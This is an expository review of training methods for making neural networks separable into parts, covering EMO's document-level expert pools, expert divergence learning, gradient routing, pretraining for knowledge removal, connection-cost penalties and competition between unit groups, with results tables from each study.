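In a standard MoE model, the router chooses experts for each token independently of the experts used in the rest of the document. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead requires all tokens in a document to choose their experts from one shared pool, which can differ between documents. Most documents stay within one domain, so document boundaries roughly indicate which tokens belong together, without anyone having to name the domains.

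To pick a pool, the training program averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. It sets the other experts' probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. For example, if a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and the pool has room for two, then every token in the document must use one of the two experts with the highest averages.

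| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Second token | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third token | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. Without the pool, the third token would have gone to expert 4. Its rescaled probabilities are 0.4 for expert 1 and 0.6 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 2. If this token is the word "the", a standard router could send it to expert 4 in every document. With a pool, the experts that handle a document's subject must also handle its common words.

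The size of the pool matters too. In shorter training runs with a fixed pool of 32 experts, the model scored 36.6% on the MMLU exam when it could use 32 experts, but 33.6% when it could use all 128. EMO therefore draws a new pool size at random for each document, which raised these scores to 37.0% and 38.1%. It also balances the load among experts over many documents at once, as Qiu and colleagues did, because balancing within small batches conflicts with restricting each document to a pool and made training unstable.

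The main model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and uses eight experts for each token. It was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min compared it with a standard model with the same architecture and training data. For each subject area, they used a few sample questions to find the experts with the highest routing probabilities, then deleted the rest.

| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by the standard model |
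|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

The standard model scores 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so a loss of 15 points leaves it little better than guessing, which gives 25%. Small random subsets of EMO's experts performed no better than guessing, so its advantage does not come from having experts that are all alike. The chosen subsets also did poorly on a mixed category of leftover subjects, where smaller models trained from scratch beat them. This suggests that each subset is specific to its subject. Showing a double dissociation would also require removing one subject's experts and measuring the damage to other subjects.

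The table below shows what the pool rule cost the full model, in percentage points on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two models as equal, but the pool rule probably lowers performance slightly, since models trained on 130 billion tokens showed the same pattern, with EMO slightly ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four benchmarks.

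The experts also specialised differently. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts the router favoured, the standard model's groups included prepositions and proper names, while EMO's included health and US politics. In EMO, tokens from the same document mostly fell into the same group, but the pool rule makes that likely whatever the experts learn. Documents on related subjects also came to use similar experts, which is more informative because the training program received no information about which documents were related.

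Much of this separation can develop late in training, although using pools from the start worked better. In another EMO run, the researchers trained a standard model on 1 trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only to the last 50 billion. This model lost 3.5 points on MMLU with only 25% of its experts and 6.9 with 12.5%, less than half of what the standard model trained without the rule lost.

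### Labels for domains

In Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025), as Wang, Bhagia and Min describe them, engineers divide the training data into domains they define in advance, such as mathematics and biomedicine, train separate experts on each, and merge the experts into one MoE model. The experts can work without one another because they were trained separately. Wang, Bhagia and Min argue that fixed domains limit the merged model's performance and make it harder to apply to new domains, but they are comparing these methods with their own.

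Fixed assignments also depend on complete labels. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested this with DEMix, an earlier method that gives each labelled domain its own expert in every layer. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with one expert for stories that mention trees or forests and another for the rest. Removing the tree expert made the model worse at tree stories when all of them were labelled, but better when some labels were missing. In the second case, the other expert had learned from the unlabelled tree stories and from far more text overall than the tree expert had.

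Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, use labels without assigning experts to domains. They average the router's probabilities over all the text in each domain and penalise pairs of domains whose averages are similar:

penalty = average of −ln JS(p_j, p_k) over all pairs of domains j and k

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two domains use the experts in the same proportions and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they share none. Suppose a layer has two experts, and code uses them in the proportions 60% and 40% while literature uses them 40% and 60%. The penalty is then 3.9. It would be 0.37 if each domain used only its own expert.

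The researchers trained models with up to 15 billion parameters, using either three labels (English, Chinese and mathematics) or 49 labels for narrower topics. The largest model averaged 35.6% on seven benchmarks with standard training, 36.3% with three labels and 36.7% with 49. In the smallest model, three labels lowered the average from 34.1% to 34.0%. Separation therefore did little or no harm to performance here, but the gains are uncertain because half of the largest model's gain with 49 labels came from one benchmark.

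To test specialisation, Li and colleagues shuffled the router's weights in one layer at a time, which sent tokens to the wrong experts. In most layers this harmed the new models more than the standard one, so the new models' experts were less interchangeable. Shuffling would also harm a model with one expert for verbs and another for prepositions, so the test does not show that a domain's experts can work alone, as EMO's experts can.

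### Choosing which weights each kind of data can change

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed, works in networks without experts. Each input passes through the whole network as usual. When the training program calculates the gradients, it multiplies the gradient along selected connections by a number the researcher has chosen for that kind of data. A 1 leaves the gradient unchanged and a 0 blocks it. Texts about viruses, for example, might then change only the weights of a few chosen units in a layer.

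In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the images from them. The researchers used images of the digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and images of the digits 5 to 9 to train only the last 16. They also penalised the absolute values of all 32 numbers and any correlation between the two halves. To test the separation, they trained a new decoder to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. The table shows this decoder's average error per pixel.

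| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Only the combination separated the digits. After plain training, the last 16 numbers were enough to rebuild any digit. With routing alone, the decoder could rebuild neither group. In a variant where each group had its own decoder during training, the decoder could rebuild both.

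Another run helps to explain why routing was not enough. A network trained only on 5 to 9, without penalties, encoded the digits 0 to 4 just as well, though it had never seen them. Digits share strokes, so a part that learns one set also carries information about the other unless training penalizes the extra information.

The penalty mattered less with photographs of 100 kinds of object. The researchers routed half the classes to each half of a layer, which separated them but significantly lowered accuracy. Their brief checks suggested that routing caused both effects and that the penalty only sharpened the separation.

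They also used gradient routing to remove knowledge from language models. In the model trained on children's stories, they added 64 units to each of five layers and routed words typical of tree stories to them. Deleting these units after training made the model worse at tree stories. Deleting them from a control model trained without routing had almost no effect, so the separation came from the routing. The method also harmed performance on other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of data routed.

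A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, was less successful at first. Deleting the units reserved for virology raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. The expected larger increase on biology appeared only after brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two of the biology texts, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

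### Preparing a network for removal

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method so that the network learns to work without the removable part. If biology is the subject to remove, texts labelled as biology update only the weights reserved for biology. While processing texts labelled as something else, the program sets those weights to zero. Unlabelled texts use and update all the weights.

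They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each feed-forward layer, plus one of 32 attention heads, for biology. After deleting this part, they compared the model with others trained without the biology articles. When the models performed equally well on other topics, theirs was worse at biology, as intended. It needed 350 steps of further training to relearn the subject, as many as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles. A model whose biology knowledge was suppressed after ordinary training relearned it in 50 steps. The separation slowed learning of general topics by about as much as cutting the training computation by 5% or 6%.

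The same method worked when some labels were missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, leaving 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the Spanish part, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In a model trained with complete labels, they also measured the gradients with all blocking turned off and found that those from Spanish text were still concentrated mainly in the Spanish weights.

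This supports the original guess about what happens once some units belong to one task. But here the labels determined which units were first assigned to each task, while ordinary training leaves that to chance.

The removal test measures only whether the rest of the network can work without the Spanish part. The Spanish part probably could not work without the rest, because Spanish text passes through the whole network during training.

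Later work extends the method to several removable parts and to larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to each feed-forward layer for each category of dangerous knowledge. Labels on the training data determine which modules learn, and an operator can later switch each module on or off. AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, reports evidence that one such model can approximate several models, each trained without one category, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to 8-billion-parameter models in reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and to 32-billion-parameter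 models in supervised fine-tuning.

Blocking gradients is much less effective if it starts after the model has learned the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds removable experts to an already trained MoE model. With gradient blocking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge after the new experts were removed, because the original experts kept what they had learned. Moving that knowledge into the new experts also required changing the routing and making the original experts forget it.

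### Charging for long connections

A penalty can produce parts without any labels. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks by reinforcement learning to move through grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles or to find the right key. They gave each unit a position on a plane and penalised each weight w by

ln(δ·|w| + 1)

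where δ grows with the distance between the two units. If δ is 1, a single weight of 2 has a penalty of 1.10, while two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39. The penalty therefore favours a few strong connections over many weak ones, like the charge per connection in simulated evolution. The training program also regularly swapped the positions of units when this shortened important connections. Both the distance charge and the swaps were necessary for the clearest modules.

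The networks developed separate parts for different directions of movement. When the researchers disabled one part by setting its weights to −50, movements along its axis fell by 83% in one network and 95% in another. Some of this drop is built in, because each part includes the weights that lead to its own movements, and making those weights large and negative suppresses the movements whatever the rest of the part does. Better evidence comes from the obstacle tasks, where disabling a part did not increase the proportion of moves that ended in failure, so the remaining parts could evidently still make sensible decisions.

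At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate was lower than without the penalty, by 11.4% in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% in a three-dimensional version and 0.8% in the key task. In the key task, even the strongest penalty did not separate the parts completely. Both parts still used the input that identified the right key, because movement in either direction depended on it.

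### Competition between groups of units

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made groups of units compete for images. Their main network sorts photographs into 100 classes. They divided one of its hidden layers into four groups, and for each image the network keeps only the most active group and sets the other three to zero. If q(x) is the distribution of activity over the groups for image x, the added loss is

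average of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x))

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The first term is low when each image clearly favours one group. The second term rewards even use of the groups across all images, which prevents one group from taking over. The loss contains no information about which classes belong together.

The network classified 57.8% of images correctly, compared with 58.8% for a plain network. The information that the chosen group carried about an image's class rose from 0.04 to 0.65 units, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four groups. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance.

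Rossigneux and Haroun tested whether the network depended on the groups. They assigned each class to the group that most often won its images, then removed each group and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell.

| Layer | Network | Loss on the group's own classes | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer | Plain | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Second hidden layer | With competition | 22.4 | 11.4 |
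| Third hidden layer | Plain | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Third hidden layer | With competition | 27.3 | 9.2 |

In the second layer, groups carried much more information about class with competition, but removing a group still hurt its own class only about 11 points more than other classes, roughly the same as without competition. In the third layer, competition raised this difference from about 7 points to 18. Other classes still lost 9 points, presumably because some of their images went to the removed group.

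### Is a grouping signal or a cost enough?

All these methods either give the network a signal about which inputs belong together or penalize it for connections or shared use. But some versions with such a signal or penalty still failed to produce separable parts.

Rossigneux and Haroun also tested an existing penalty on connections between groups chosen in advance. In the second hidden layer, it raised the information about class only from 0.036 to 0.049. Removing its groups had selective effects, but the groups divided the classes very unevenly. The penalty may have worked better in the grid tasks because each direction of movement had its own input coordinates and output actions. The task of sorting photographs is not already divided in this way.

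Penalising shared use was not enough to produce separable parts either. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept their competition loss but left all four groups active during training. The groups still specialised in particular classes, but the network performed poorly when only the winning group remained active. The specialised groups depended on each other, so a part probably has to be trained to work alone if it is to be usable alone.

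During training, EMO closes off the experts outside a document's pool, and Shilov and colleagues switch off the removable part so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. In the 2024 version of gradient routing, every part stayed active throughout training, which may be why removing the virology units hurt the model's performance on ordinary text so much. The 2025 version also blocks gradients in a different place, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the cause.

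How much of an input one part has to handle also seems to matter. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a comparison network with an ordinary learned router and load balancing, and its four groups specialised by class nearly as much as those in their own method (0.50 against 0.64). This router had no added signal about which images belonged together, but it sent each whole image to one group. A language model's router can split a document among many experts, so one expert can process the prepositions from every document and another the names.

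ModuleFormer, an earlier MoE language model, fits this explanation. Its training rewards a strong statistical link between tokens and experts but does not require a document's tokens to share experts. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it, their version did no better than a standard MoE model and deteriorated badly when run with fewer than 40% of its experts. Standard MoE models may therefore lack separable parts more because their training does not push them to keep each document within one set of experts than because it does not use domain labels.
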